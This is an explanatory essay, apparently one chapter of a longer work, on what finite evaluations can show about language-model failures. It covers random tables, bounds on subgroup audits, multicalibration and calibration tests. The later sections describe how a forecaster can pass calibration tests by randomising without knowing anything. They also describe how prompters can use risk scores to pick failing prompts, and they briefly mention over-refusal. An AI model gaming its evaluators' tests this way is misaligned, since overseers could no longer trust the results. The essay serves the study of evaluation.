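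Zhou, Vossler and colleagues saw this happen in their simulations. They ran a further test in which the auditor bets that the chosen strategy won't find a weakness, and a win means the model passes. Auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed models with a serious weakness in chemistry. The verdict was correct about those audits, but the researchers warn that people might take it as a verdict on the model. They also prove that no valid test can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the auditor has used up a preset budget of prompts, because the next prompt might still reveal a weakness.

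If the auditor's strategy is certain to find a weak group whenever one exists, passing does show that a model is sound, but only in the limit as the budget grows. Even then, "sound" depends on the size of the smallest group that counts. In the simulations, the claim was that accuracy is at least 85% on every group making up 5% or more of the questions, which means that W(0.05) is at most 15%. The model in the running example should pass, because its W(0.05) is 12.2%, but it still gets 30% of fraction problems wrong.

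## What a finite evaluation can establish

Von Mises' two conditions are about limits, so no finite test can confirm or contradict them. A model could fail on each of its first million prompts and still produce a collective with a failure rate of 1%, if its later failures were rare and irregular enough.

Kolmogorov long believed that this left the frequency theory without a practical use, since every real application has a finite number of trials. He also thought that nobody could state the theory rigorously for a finite number of trials, but in 1963 he found a way to do it.

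### Kolmogorov's random tables

In *On tables of random numbers* (1963), Kolmogorov defined randomness for a finite table of 0s and 1s relative to a finite set of selection algorithms. These algorithms are the card-turning rules described earlier, which can take the terms in any order.

*On the Role of the Law of Large Numbers in the Theory of Randomness* (Muchnik and Semenov, 2003) defines randomness using a minimum length n and a margin ε. A table is random relative to a set of rules if, whenever one of the rules selects n or more terms, the share of 1s among them is within ε of 1/2. The definition excludes shorter selections because they are often lopsided. A selection of one term, for instance, is either all 1s or all 0s.

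If the set contained every possible rule, one of them would select only 1s or only 0s, as in Kamke's argument. With a finite table, we can ask how many rules are too many. Kolmogorov proved that a random table exists whenever n is at least 1/ε⁴ and the number of rules is below

e^(2nε²(1 − ε))

He measured the size of a set of rules in bits, as the binary logarithm of their number. A table can withstand about 2nε² log₂ e bits of rules, so doubling n squares the number of rules it can withstand. With a margin ε of 10 percentage points and selections of at least n = 10,000 terms, the limit is 260 bits after the small correction for ε, or about 10⁷⁸ rules.

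The proof is a finite version of the argument for Wald's theorem. Toss a fair coin to fill in the table. Whatever order a rule turns the cards in, each new card is still a fair toss, so the chance that the rule selects n or more terms with a bias of at least ε is less than

e^(−2nε²(1 − ε))

The chance that at least one rule on the list succeeds is at most the number of rules times the bound on a single rule's chance of success. If this product is below 1, there is a table on which every rule fails. Wald's proof adds up infinitely many probabilities that are all zero, while Kolmogorov's adds up finitely many that are very small.

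For a margin of one percentage point, the condition requires n to be at least 100 million. Kolmogorov needed the condition because his definition covers selections of every length from n upwards, so the proof has to add up the chances of a bias at all those lengths.

### How many rules are too many

Kolmogorov also showed that with enough rules, no table is random. His rules divide the start of the table into segments, and each rule leaves out half of one segment and takes everything else. In any table, at least one of these rules leaves out enough extra 0s or 1s to shift the balance between them by ε. There are about 2^(4nε) such rules, or 4nε bits. For n of 100 million and ε of one percentage point, his results show that any set of up to about 28,600 bits of rules leaves some table random, while some sets of 4.2 million bits leave none. He tried to close this gap and failed, and he later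 reminded readers of the Russian translation that the problem was still open.

Muchnik and Semenov solved it by choosing the rules at random instead of the table. Each rule picks n of the table's L places. If n is a small part of L, a random selection from any given table has a bias of at least ε with probability roughly e^(−2nε²). They draw enough rules that, for any given table, the chance that none of them selects a sample with at least this bias is less than 1 in 2^L. Since there are only 2^L tables, some set of rules must contain, for every table, at least one rule that selects such a sample.

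For a table of 10 billion terms, with n and ε as before, such a set has about 29,400 bits, so Kolmogorov's 28,600 was almost exactly right. In a short announcement of the result, Semenov and Muchnik (2003) add that it generalises from 1/2 to other frequencies, such as a failure rate of 1%. Their proof doesn't specify the rules, and they left open whether a fast program could apply such a set.

An evaluator who tries enough rules for selecting prompts will find a biased selection in any log of failures, including one that a fair coin produced. A biased selection is evidence of a real weakness only if the number of rules the evaluator might have tried is small compared with e^(2nε²).

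### The price of a complicated rule

Kolmogorov's theorem guarantees that a good table exists, but it doesn't say how far a particular rule can go wrong on a particular table. Ratsaby (2009), in *Random Scattering of Bits by Prediction*, gives a bound that does, for sequences in which 0s and 1s should be equally common:

bias ≤ c × √((D + K + 2 log₂ K) / n)

Here n is the number of terms the rule selects, and the bias is the distance between their share of 1s and 1/2. D is the sequence's randomness deficiency, the number of bits by which its shortest description is shorter than the sequence itself (its length minus its Kolmogorov complexity). K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule, and 2 log₂ K is a small overhead for marking where that program ends. The constant c is the same for all sequences and rules.

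The bound holds because a biased selection can be compressed. If the share of 1s among the n selected terms is off by ε, a good code can shorten those terms by about 2nε² log₂ e bits, the same quantity as in Kolmogorov's theorem. We can describe the whole sequence by giving the rule's program, the selected terms in compressed form and the remaining terms as they are. The program takes K + 2 log₂ K bits. The net saving can't be more than D, since no description saves more than the shortest one. Solving for ε gives the bound, with c a little under 0.6 if we ignore some smaller corrections.

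For example, suppose a sequence of a million terms has a deficiency of 10 bits, which makes it about as random as a typical series of coin tosses. If a rule with a 200-bit program selects 100,000 terms, the share of 1s among them can differ from one half by at most about 3 percentage points. If it selects only 1,000 terms, the limit is 28 percentage points. Kamke's rule, which selects exactly the 1s, doesn't contradict the bound because its program has to contain the list of their places. For a random sequence of a million terms, that list takes close to a million bits, so the bound allows any bias.

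A developer can't use this bound to certify a model, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. A compression program can show that D is at least a certain size, but it can't show that D is small. If a secret key determines which prompts fail, D is very large given the prompts, but an ordinary compression program won't detect this.

Ratsaby used compression to study the mistakes of simple learning programs. Each program learned to predict the next bit of a random source from the previous 1 to 10 bits, and Ratsaby ran 10,000 trials with different amounts of training. The good learners' mistakes looked much like independent coin tosses, while the poor learners' tended to be unusually complex or to have the wrong frequencies of short patterns. This makes sense, because a better learner would have used any pattern left in the mistakes. But a source of random bits is far simpler than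 a language model's traffic.

Ville showed that an infinite sequence can have the right frequencies under every listed rule and still be plainly non-random, but frequencies are a better guide in the finite case. Muchnik and Semenov prove that if a very long table has a description shorter than itself by a fixed fraction, some card-turning rule will select terms with a biased share of 1s. The rule's program need not get longer as the table does. However, in the part of the proof with explicit constants, the tables have more than 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ terms.

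### Fixed filters and independent prompts

A developer usually has a simpler problem. The list of filters is fixed before the test, each filter reads only the current prompt, and the prompts are independent draws from ordinary traffic. The outcomes of the prompts that a filter keeps are then independent too, and each has the same chance of being a failure. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, applies to n such outcomes. The chance that the observed failure rate differs from the true one by ε or more is at most

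2e^(−2nε²)

For M filters, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most M times as large. This step is called the union bound. If we are willing to accept a chance δ of being wrong about any filter, each filter must keep at least

n = ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²)

prompts. For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, so that ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the formula gives:

| Filters on the list | Prompts that each filter must keep |
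|---|---|
| 1 | 18,400 |
| 1,000 | 53,000 |
| 1 million | 87,500 |
| 1 billion | 122,000 |

Going from a thousand filters to a million increases the number of prompts needed by only 65%. The number of prompts grows with the logarithm of the number of filters, so each tenfold increase in filters adds 11,500 prompts. The filters can also share prompts. A long fraction problem in English counts towards the filters for length, language and fractions, and the union bound holds however much the filters overlap.

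Narrow filters take more traffic to test because the formula counts only the prompts that a filter keeps. With 1,000 filters on the list, one that keeps half the traffic needs about 106,000 prompts in total, roughly one day's traffic in the running example. The fraction filter keeps 2%, so it needs 2.65 million prompts, nearly four weeks of traffic. A filter that keeps one prompt in a million would need about 1,450 years of traffic.

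Instead of waiting for prompts of the right kind, an evaluator can write them, as Kim and colleagues did with their mathematics templates. But this works only for kinds of prompt that someone has already thought of, and the generated prompts may fail more or less often than those that users write.

Halving the margin ε quadruples the number of prompts required. Hoeffding's inequality requires more prompts than necessary when failures are rare, because it allows for failure rates near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. Suppose each of 1,000 filters shows a failure rate of at most 1%, and the developer wants to rule out a true rate of 2% or more for any of them. A sharper inequality, the Chernoff bound, reduces the requirement from 53,000 prompts per filter to about 3,200. For a million filters, the requirement is about 5,400 prompts per filter.

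All these figures assume that the prompts are independent. A test set of 500 questions, each worded 100 ways, contains 50,000 prompts, but a model that misunderstands one question may fail on all 100 wordings. The true uncertainty could therefore be closer to that of a test with 500 independent prompts.

### No failures in n prompts

If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about e^(−qn) when q is small. This falls to 5% when qn is about 3, so after n prompts without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This bound is 1% after 300 prompts and 0.1% after 3,000.

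If 1,000 filters each keep n prompts and none of them shows a failure, the union bound gives an upper confidence bound of about 10/n on the failure rate, which holds for all the filters together. Going from one filter to 1,000 only a little more than triples the number of prompts each filter must keep to give the same bound.

A clean result for the whole traffic says much less about its parts. Imagine a kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of the traffic and always makes the model fail. A sample of 3,000 prompts would contain three of these on average, but about one sample in twenty would contain none. A developer with such a sample would correctly report that no failures had occurred, while anyone who knew about the kind could make the model fail every time. (For failures much rarer than one in the size of the sample, a developer has to extrapolate instead of counting.)

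### Filters chosen after looking at the results

The union bound protects an evaluator who picks the worst filter from a list fixed in advance, but not one who makes up a filter after seeing which prompts failed. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, point out that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the group of people it misclassified. They call this overfitting, meaning that the description of the group fits the accidents of one data set and won't hold for another. Defining the group this way applies Kamke's rule to people.

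The same thing can happen with reasonable filters. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts at random, and an evaluator tries 1,000 unrelated filters, each of which keeps 100 of the test prompts. A typical filter will keep one failure, but the one with the most failures will almost certainly keep at least five, and often six. An evaluator who reports only that filter will almost certainly report a failure rate at least five times the average, and a second test on 100 new prompts of the same kind will probably find one failure or none.

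The usual remedy is to hold some data back. The evaluator can search the rest in any way they like, choose a single filter, and then measure the model's failure rate on the held-out prompts that the filter selects. Because this tests only one filter, 18,400 such prompts are enough for a one-point margin, however many filters the evaluator tried beforehand.

The held-out test works properly only once. If the evaluator sees the result, adjusts the filter and tests it again on the same prompts, the new filter depends partly on those prompts. The damage depends on how much the evaluator learns from each test. If the evaluator learns only a yes or a no, 20 tests can lead to at most 2²⁰ different filters, or about a million, because each answer has only two possible values. The table's figure of 87,500 prompts would be enough to cover all of them. No number that small would be enough if the evaluator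 read every failed prompt before writing the next filter.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem for an algorithm that looks for groups of people for whom a program's predicted probabilities are wrong, corrects the predictions and then looks again. Each correction changes which groups the algorithm examines next, so nobody can list them in advance. Drawing a new sample for every round would be safe but would require much more data. The paper instead uses differential privacy, which adds a little random noise to each answer so that no single person's data has much effect on it. This prevents the search from adapting to the peculiarities of the sample. In the paper's guarantee, it replaces a factor of 1/γ⁶ in the number of samples with 1/γ^1.5, where γ is the share of the population in the smallest group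 the guarantee covers. For groups of 2%, the factor falls from about 16 billion to about 350.

Betting tests avoid the problem in another way, since the auditor stakes money on each prompt before seeing its outcome.

### Why the worst filter is hard to find

Having enough data to judge every filter is of little use if there are too many filters to try. Kearns and colleagues consider the 2^d groups defined by combining d attributes, such as race, sex and disability. The amount of data needed to estimate a frequency for every group grows only in proportion to d, but the time to check the groups one by one grows in proportion to 2^d.

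Twenty yes-or-no features of a prompt give about a million combinations, which a computer can check easily, but 300 features give about 10⁹⁰. By the formula above, roughly a million prompts in each selection would be enough to measure all the failure rates to within a percentage point, but no computer could check that many combinations. This leaves open whether an algorithm could find the worst filter without trying them all.

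Kearns et al. and Hébert-Johnson et al. independently showed that problems of this sort are equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which computer scientists already believed to be hard. In agnostic learning, the learner receives labeled examples and a class of possible rules, with no guarantee that any rule in the class fits the labels well. In the weak version, if some rule in the class agrees with the labels noticeably better than chance, the learner must find a rule that also does better than chance, though perhaps by a smaller margin. The rule it finds doesn't have to belong to the class.

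We can label each prompt by whether the model failed on it. If a filter keeps a share q of the traffic, and the prompts it keeps fail at a rate g above the average, the covariance between being kept and failing is q × g. A filter with a raised failure rate therefore predicts the labels better than chance. An algorithm that could always find such a filter would be a weak agnostic learner, and a weak agnostic learner could do the auditor's job.

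An auditor who looks for values of q × g of at least one point would miss the fraction filter, for which the product is 2% × 29 points, or 0.58 points. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) describe multiplying by group size as a statistical concession in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, because estimates for small groups are unreliable. Like W(a), this weighting suits an audit meant to protect groups of people better than one meant to stop an attacker.

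The evidence that weak agnostic learning is hard comes largely from cryptography. Suppose the class has one filter for each possible key of the keyed functions described earlier. An auditor who could efficiently find even one filter that did noticeably better than chance would have broken the function. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that, under cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case time grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. Even a small power of 10⁹⁰ can be far too much. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) finds that a related kind of audit also becomes harder as the class grows and as the violations to be detected get smaller.

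Much simpler classes are also hard. Kearns and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm is likely to work in every case, even for plain combinations of features or for halfspaces, which are rules that add up weighted features and select a case if the total exceeds a threshold. Hsu and colleagues asked whether auditing gets easier when the features follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). They show that, under a cryptographic assumption, auditing halfspaces is still hard, even if the auditor only has to say whether a badly treated group exists. They found an efficient method for halfspaces with a threshold of zero, but when the Gaussian features are centred on zero, those halfspaces always select exactly half the population, so they can't pick out a narrow kind of prompt.

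### What heuristic search can still do

These results concern the worst case, and people train programs every day on problems that are hard in the worst case. The equivalence that Kearns and colleagues proved applies to each data set separately, so if an ordinary learning method does well on a particular model's failures, it will find a bad filter for that model. They tested this on data about communities and crime, with 18 protected attributes. Using simple regression as the auditor, they trained classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across groups defined by halfspaces.

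Hsu and colleagues object that regression is not guaranteed to find the worst group, so the rates might be less equal than they looked. Similarly, they object that general-purpose optimisation software may wrongly report that no badly treated group exists, because rounding errors and shortcuts in the search can make it miss one.

This objection applies only when a search finds nothing. If a heuristic finds a filter that selects prompts with a high failure rate, the evaluator can confirm the result on held-out prompts, regardless of how the heuristic found it. If it finds nothing, the evaluator has learned only that this method failed on this data. That result is more convincing if several different methods also find nothing.

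An attacker with the same data and no inside knowledge faces the same difficulty, since the evaluator could have used any efficient method that the attacker can. But the evaluator has to finish before the model is released, while attackers can keep searching as long as it is in use, with better methods and more examples of its failures.

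## Failures that are unpredictable beyond a stated risk

Every useful model does worse on some prompts than on others, so its failures are never a collective relative to a rule class that can tell the hard prompts from the easy ones. A weaker criterion allows failure rates to differ between prompts if somebody states the difference in advance. A risk score gives each prompt a probability of failure, written sₙ for the nth prompt, and the scores pass if

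average of (xₙ − sₙ) over the selected prompts ≈ 0

for every selection rule in the class. A rule may read the prompt, its score and the earlier record, but not the outcome xₙ. If every prompt has the same score p, the condition says that every selection has the failure rate p, which is von Mises' condition again.

### Dawid's weather forecasters

Philip Dawid proposed this criterion in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985) for forecasts of events such as rain. Belot restates it in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013) for a forecaster who gives a probability of snow each day. A selection rule may choose days using the earlier weather and that day's forecast. The forecaster is computably calibrated if, for every computable rule that selects infinitely many days, the average of outcome minus forecast over the selected days tends to zero.

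Dawid proved that any two sequences of forecasts that meet the criterion must agree in the long run. Suppose two computable forecasters meet it, and we select the days on which the first forecast is more than 5 points above the second. If there were infinitely many such days, the share of snowy days among them would have to match both average forecasts. It can't, because those averages differ by more than 5 points, so there can be only finitely many such days.

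Dawid concluded that the agreed values are the correct probabilities for that sequence, but only relative to the information the forecasters use. If a secret key determines which 1% of prompts fail, the correct probability of failure for each new prompt is 1% for an outsider and either 0% or 100% for someone who holds the key.

This definition relies on selection rules, so Ville's objection applies to it too. Vovk and Shen, in *Prequential Randomness*, therefore let a gambler bet at odds that the forecaster sets, and call the record random if no computable betting strategy makes the gambler infinitely rich. They also let the gambler see side information, such as the prompt. At a score of 30%, a $1 stake on a failure returns $3.33 if the model fails, and at 0.41% it returns about $244. An auditor who bets on failures in fraction problems makes a large profit if every prompt is scored at 1%,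 but only breaks even on average if the odds are set by these separate scores.

### Two scores for the running example

The table compares a flat score of 1% with a score of 30% for fraction problems and 0.41% for everything else. The last two columns give the average of outcome minus score, in percentage points.

| Selected prompts | Share that fail | Flat score | Two-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
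| All | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Fraction problems | 30% | +29 | 0 |
| All others | 0.41% | −0.59 | 0 |
| 600 fraction problems that always fail, if there are such | 100% | +99 | +70 |

The two-level score passes when tested with the filter that separates the two kinds, and the flat score doesn't. In the last row, the model fails the same 600 problems every time. A filter that recognised them would show that the two-level score is biased too.

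The flat score does pass the ordinary calibration test, which requires only that 1% of the prompts with a score of 1% fail. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in their survey of the field, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, that always predicting the average is perfectly calibrated, and so is predicting each event's true probability.

Gopalan and Hu also report that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure a small departure from calibration. The most popular measure averages the distance between each score and the failure rate at that score. Raising the flat 1% score by a thousandth of a percentage point on prompts where the model fails, and lowering it by as much on the rest, makes this measure jump from zero to about two percentage points, though the scores hardly change. Newer measures avoid such jumps, but none yet has all the properties Gopalan and Hu want.

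### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. In each group, about a fraction v of the prompts with score v must fail. A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that each group's average score match its failure rate.

For example, suppose half of the fraction problems have a score of 10% but a failure rate of 50%, and the other half have a score of 50% but a failure rate of 10%. The average score and the overall failure rate are both 30%, so the scores are multiaccurate for fraction problems. They are not multicalibrated, because the score is wrong within each half. Dawid's rules would also find this error, since they can depend on the forecast.

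Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibrated scores exist for any collection of large groups. They also proved that a program only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups can compute these scores, however complicated the true failure probabilities are. Their method can start from any score. It finds a group for which the score is biased, corrects the score for that group and searches again. If every prompt starts with a score of 1%, one correction raises the score for fraction problems to the observed 30% and another lowers the score for the rest to 0.41%.

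The process has to end because each correction reduces the average squared difference between score and outcome. The reduction is the share of prompts corrected times the square of the correction. For fraction problems that is 0.02 × 0.29², or about 0.0017, out of an initial 0.0099. That average can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of corrections of any given size are possible. Finding the group to correct takes the most computation, because it is the auditing problem that is hard in the worst case.

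A group can look well calibrated because errors inside it cancel. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, multicalibrated a score by topic for the small model Qwen3-8B. On computer-security questions where the score gave the model a 70–80% chance of being right, the average confidence was 76.1% and the accuracy 74.7%. But the accuracy was 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers and 90.6% when it did not. The second group had only 53 answers and the first had fewer, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, adding groups based on the reasoning reduced the squared error on all four benchmarks they tried, by 4.5% to 15.0%.

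A prompt filter can't use these groups directly, because the reasoning doesn't exist until the model starts to respond. But an operator can read the reasoning before the user sees the answer, and so may be able to predict failures that the prompter can't.

### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, describe the same requirement as a guessing game. An inspector, which is a computer program, receives a prompt from the ordinary traffic together with an outcome. The outcome is either what the model really did or the result of a simulated draw that gives a failure with probability equal to the score. The inspector outputs 1 or 0. The scores are outcome indistinguishable relative to a class of inspectors if, for each one,

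|P(output 1 on real outcomes) − P(output 1 on simulated outcomes)| ≤ ε

Any filter can be turned into an inspector that outputs 1 when the filter selects the prompt and the outcome is a failure. The inspector built from the fraction filter outputs 1 on 0.60% of real pairs, but on only 0.02% of pairs simulated with the flat score and 0.60% of those simulated with the two-level score. Conversely, each inspector defines two sets of prompts, those for which it outputs 1 given a failure and those for which it outputs 1 given a success. If the scores are unbiased on both sets, the inspector outputs 1 equally often on real and simulated pairs. This version of the game is therefore equivalent to multiaccuracy, for closely related classes of inspectors and groups. If the inspector also receives the score, the game is equivalent to multicalibration.

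Dwork and colleagues define two stronger versions, one in which the inspector can request the score of any prompt and one in which it can read the scoring program's code. Scores that fool these inspectors can be much harder to compute. In the weaker versions, the scoring program needs to be at most about s/ε² in size for inspectors of size s. If inspectors can make q queries, the known construction needs about s × q^(1/ε²), ignoring constants in the exponent. Under a standard assumption that a counting problem on networks is hard, no general method can do much better. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should be able to query a scoring program, because a list of its past scores supports only weaker tests.

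Passing the tests doesn't make the scores true. A flat score of 1% can pass even when a secret key determines which prompts fail. With finite data and a limited list of groups, two scores can pass the same tests and still disagree about many prompts. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, turn the reasoning behind Dawid's long-run agreement into a practical method. They select the prompts on which one score is well above the other and measure the failure rate there. That rate can't match both scores, so at least one is wrong and can be corrected, which also reduces its squared error. Repeating this quickly produces scores that nearly agree on, say, 99% of the traffic. The rest is then small enough for an operator to have experts review it.

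### A passing score is a map for both sides

The two-level score passes for the fraction filter, but someone who sends only fraction problems still gets wrong answers 30% of the time, and they can use the score to choose those prompts. Passing does limit the failure rate a rule can reach. Any rule in the class selects prompts whose failure rate is close to their average score, so no rule can get far above the highest score. The exploitability gap is therefore at most about 30% − 1%, or 29 points, and the fraction filter reaches it.

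The operator can use the same information to decide which answers to check. Suppose a wrong answer costs $20 and a $1 check catches every error. Checking is then worthwhile when the score is above 5%. With the flat score, the operator never checks, and 1,000 wrong answers a day cost $20,000. With the two-level score, the operator pays $2,000 to check the fraction problems and loses $8,000 on the 400 errors in the other problems, for a total of $10,000. Gopalan and Hu explain that someone who has only a calibrated score can do no better than to treat it as the true probability, and that their average loss will then match the loss calculated from the score.

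With the checks in place, a prompter who sends only fraction problems gets no wrong answers. They can still raise the operator's costs, since checking 50,000 fraction problems would cost $50,000. The operator could route these prompts to a stronger model or have the model abstain. Abstaining avoids the cost of checking, but it withholds 1,400 correct answers a day, which is a different kind of failure called over-refusal. Fedorova and colleagues suggest attaching a warning to answers that are probably wrong and withholding only those that are probably unsafe.

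### Predicting the failure rate of a new stream

Suitable scores also let an operator predict how often the model will fail when the mix of prompts changes. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) proved this for statistics about populations, for example when a hospital wants to apply results from another hospital's patients to its own.

For each prompt u, let w(u) be the number of times more common it is in the new stream than in ordinary traffic. The failure rate in the new stream is then the average of w(u) × x over ordinary traffic, where x is the outcome. The operator's prediction is the average score in the new stream, which equals the average of w(u) × s(u) over ordinary traffic. The error of the prediction is the difference:

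average of w(u) × (x − s(u)) over ordinary traffic

This is the condition from the start of the section, with weights in place of a yes-or-no selection. If the scores keep this average within α of zero for every weighting in some class, they predict the failure rate to within α on every stream whose weighting is in the class. The operator needs no outcomes from the new stream. Multiaccuracy is enough for this, as *HappyMap* (2023) also notes. If the true weighting is outside the class, the possible error grows with its distance from the nearest weighting in the class. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which multicalibration itself carries over to the new stream.

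If a prompter raises fraction problems to half of the stream, they become 25 times as common as before, and other prompts become about half as common. The two-level scores then average 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 0.41%, or about 15%, which is the failure rate the prompter gets, while the flat score still predicts 1%.

A chosen stream is a shift of this kind because the prompter changes how often each prompt arrives but not how the model responds to it. The theorem assumes that the chance of failure for a given prompt stays the same, which no longer holds if the operator updates the model. The weights also cannot describe a prompt that never occurs in ordinary traffic, since w(u) would be infinite. A prompter who has learned that gpt-oss-20b mishandles 2/7 can choose problems with that fraction over problems with others, and the class may not contain that weighting.

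The guarantee limits only a group's bias multiplied by its share of the traffic, so rare kinds of prompt need a very small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1 points, the bias on fraction problems could still be 5 points, and the model could fail every time on a kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of the traffic, even if the stated risk is near zero.

Kim, Kern and colleagues tested the method on two American health surveys with different mixes of people. The 15-year death rate was 27.67% in the first and 17.57% in the second. A standard prediction program trained on the first survey missed the second survey's rate by 1.11 points, and by 0.52 points after multicalibration. For people aged 18 to 24, whose true rate was 2.23%, multicalibration reduced the error from 6.03 points to 1.76, which is still large for such a low rate. The choice of class also mattered in a second experiment, on voting.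 Scores corrected with decision trees did well when a decision tree also described the shift, but had considerable errors when a smoother formula did.

### Oakes' example and forecasters who randomise

A forecaster who issues one score at a time and learns each outcome before issuing the next can build a good calibration record without understanding what they are forecasting.

Forecasters who don't randomise can't guarantee a good record, however much they know. In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, Oakes (1985) let the true chance of rain each day depend on the forecast so that the two are never equal. Belot gives a simpler version, in which it snows exactly when the forecast is below 50%. On days with forecasts below 50%, the average of outcome minus forecast is then more than 50 percentage points. On the other days, it is −50 points or lower. At least one of these two selections is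 infinite, so the forecaster isn't calibrated.

A forecaster who chooses each forecast partly at random, and keeps the draw hidden until the weather is settled, can be almost certain of being calibrated on any sequence of outcomes without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Vohra (2011) review their proof of this in *Calibration*. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who controls the weather and may also randomise. If the opponent had to reveal their strategy first, the forecaster could calculate each day's chance of snow, announce it to, say, the nearest hundredth, and be very nearly calibrated. The minimax theorem of game theory shows that going second gives no advantage in a finite game of this type if both players may randomise, so the forecaster has a single random strategy that is very nearly calibrated against any opponent.

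The forecaster only needs to randomly round a calculated forecast up or down. But *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) shows that if the possible forecasts always stay at least a fixed distance apart, an opponent can keep the calibration error at a quarter of that distance or more. For forecasts in whole percentage points, this is only a quarter of a point.

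Adding more tests doesn't help. Ehud Lehrer extended the result to selection rules that depend on past outcomes. In *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* (2003), Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra extended it to any countable list of such rules, which could include all of Dawid's computable rules, even when the test also sorts the selected days by forecast. Alvaro Sandroni then proved the same for every test that gives a verdict after finitely many days and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Keeping the test secret doesn't help either because, as Foster and Vohra explain, a secret test amounts to a random choice among known tests, and such a mixture is itself a test to which the theorem applies.

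Gaming the test takes many forecasts. According to Gopalan and Hu, the total error of Foster and Vohra's original method grows like T^(2/3) over T forecasts. Ignoring constants, the average error is about 10 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and 1 percentage point after a million.

### When the prompts come before the scores

A risk score is normally computed from the prompt, so the prompt comes before the score. Whether the results about forecasters still hold depends on who knows the scoring program and when the forecaster sees the outcomes.

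| Arrangement | Does Oakes' example apply? | Can someone who knows nothing pass by randomising? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompter picks each prompt knowing how it will score; forecaster sees earlier outcomes | Yes, if the prompter can tell which prompts fail | Yes, for ordinary calibration, if the draw stays hidden |
| Prompts fixed without regard to the scores; forecaster sees earlier outcomes | No | Yes |
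| Prompts fixed without regard to the scores; all scores handed in before any outcome is known | No | No |

Oakes' example needs outcomes that respond to the scores. If an evaluator draws the prompts from ordinary traffic and the model stays the same, nothing adjusts the outcomes to make the scores wrong, so scores without any randomness, like 30% and 0.41%, can pass. But somebody with a copy of the model and the scoring program can recreate the example, even with a list written in advance, by picking prompts that fail despite a score below 50% and prompts that succeed despite a higher one.

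Passing by randomising works on every sequence, including one that an evaluator fixed beforehand. Once the prompts are fixed, each filter selects a fixed set of places, so the theorem of Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra covers any countable list of filters. If the fraction filter is on the list, the forecaster's scores for fraction problems will eventually average about 30%, because the earlier outcomes reveal the rate. Those scores are correct about the record so far, but they don't show that the forecaster knows anything about filters that aren't on the list, or could have predicted the first thousand outcomes. Foster and Vohra write that calibration guarantees agreement with the past when the forecaster looks back, and that agreement with the future requires a much stronger property.

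If the forecaster must submit every score before seeing any outcome, randomising no longer helps. One model might fail on every prompt in the list and another on none, so a forecaster who can't tell which model they are scoring would need scores whose average is close to both 100% and 0%, which is impossible. Dwork and colleagues' game has this requirement, since it compares fixed scores with the actual outcomes on a fixed stream of prompts. By contrast, in the tests Sandroni studied, a forecaster only has to do as well as the true probabilities would in the hypothetical world where they do worst.

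An evaluator can create this arrangement by freezing the scoring program and testing it on fresh prompts. The developer then gains nothing by randomising, but can still benefit from a weak list of filters. A developer who knows only that the model gives wrong answers 1% of the time can state a 1% risk for every prompt, and this will pass if every filter on the list selects prompts that the model gets wrong about 1% of the time.

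## How predictable the errors and refusals of language models are

Even a crude filter, such as one that counts the words in a prompt, can find prompts on which real models fail much more often than average. Programs far simpler than a language model provide the clearest example of mistakes that do behave like a von Mises collective.

### Mistakes that look like coin tosses

Ratsaby tested simple learning programs in 10,000 trials on sequences of bits. Each new bit had a 70% chance of being the opposite of the bit k places earlier, where k was 3, 4, 5 or 6. Each program counted how often 0 and 1 followed each pattern of recent bits in a training sequence of 100 to 10,000 bits, then predicted every bit of a new sequence of 1,000.

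Ratsaby treats such a program as a selection rule. The program selects each bit it predicts will be 0, so every 1 among the selected bits is a mistake. A program that predicts well is a gambling system against the source, because 1s make up half of all the bits but only 30% of the bits it selects.

The best possible program has a 30% chance of being wrong about the next bit, whatever has happened so far. Its mistakes therefore form a collective, with probability 1, relative to any countable list of rules that use the past. This fits Ratsaby's finding that the good learners' mistakes looked much like tosses of a biased coin.

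Suppose each bit in a sequence differs from the bit k places earlier 70% of the time. A program that looks back fewer than k places can't detect this pattern, so it is wrong half the time. Someone who looks back k places can exploit this by selecting the predictions that match the bit k places earlier. Of those predictions, 70% are wrong, so the exploitability gap is 20 percentage points. Ratsaby (2009) didn't measure this gap, but reports in *Learning, Complexity and Information Density* that the mistakes abruptly stop behaving like coin tosses when a program becomes too simple for its source.

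*How Random Are a Learner's Mistakes?* (Ratsaby, 2009) also derives a limit on how far the share of 1s among the selected bits can differ from their share in the whole sequence. The limit is looser for programs that look back further and shrinks towards zero as the selection gets longer. This limit can't be right for a program that predicts well, since 1s make up 30% of its selection however long it gets.

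These results don't carry over to a model that answers questions. Even the best program in the experiment is wrong 30% of the time because the source is partly random. A question like "What is 84 × 2/7?" has no such randomness, and a good enough model would never get it wrong. A model's errors on such questions come from its own limitations and from the random draws it makes while writing.

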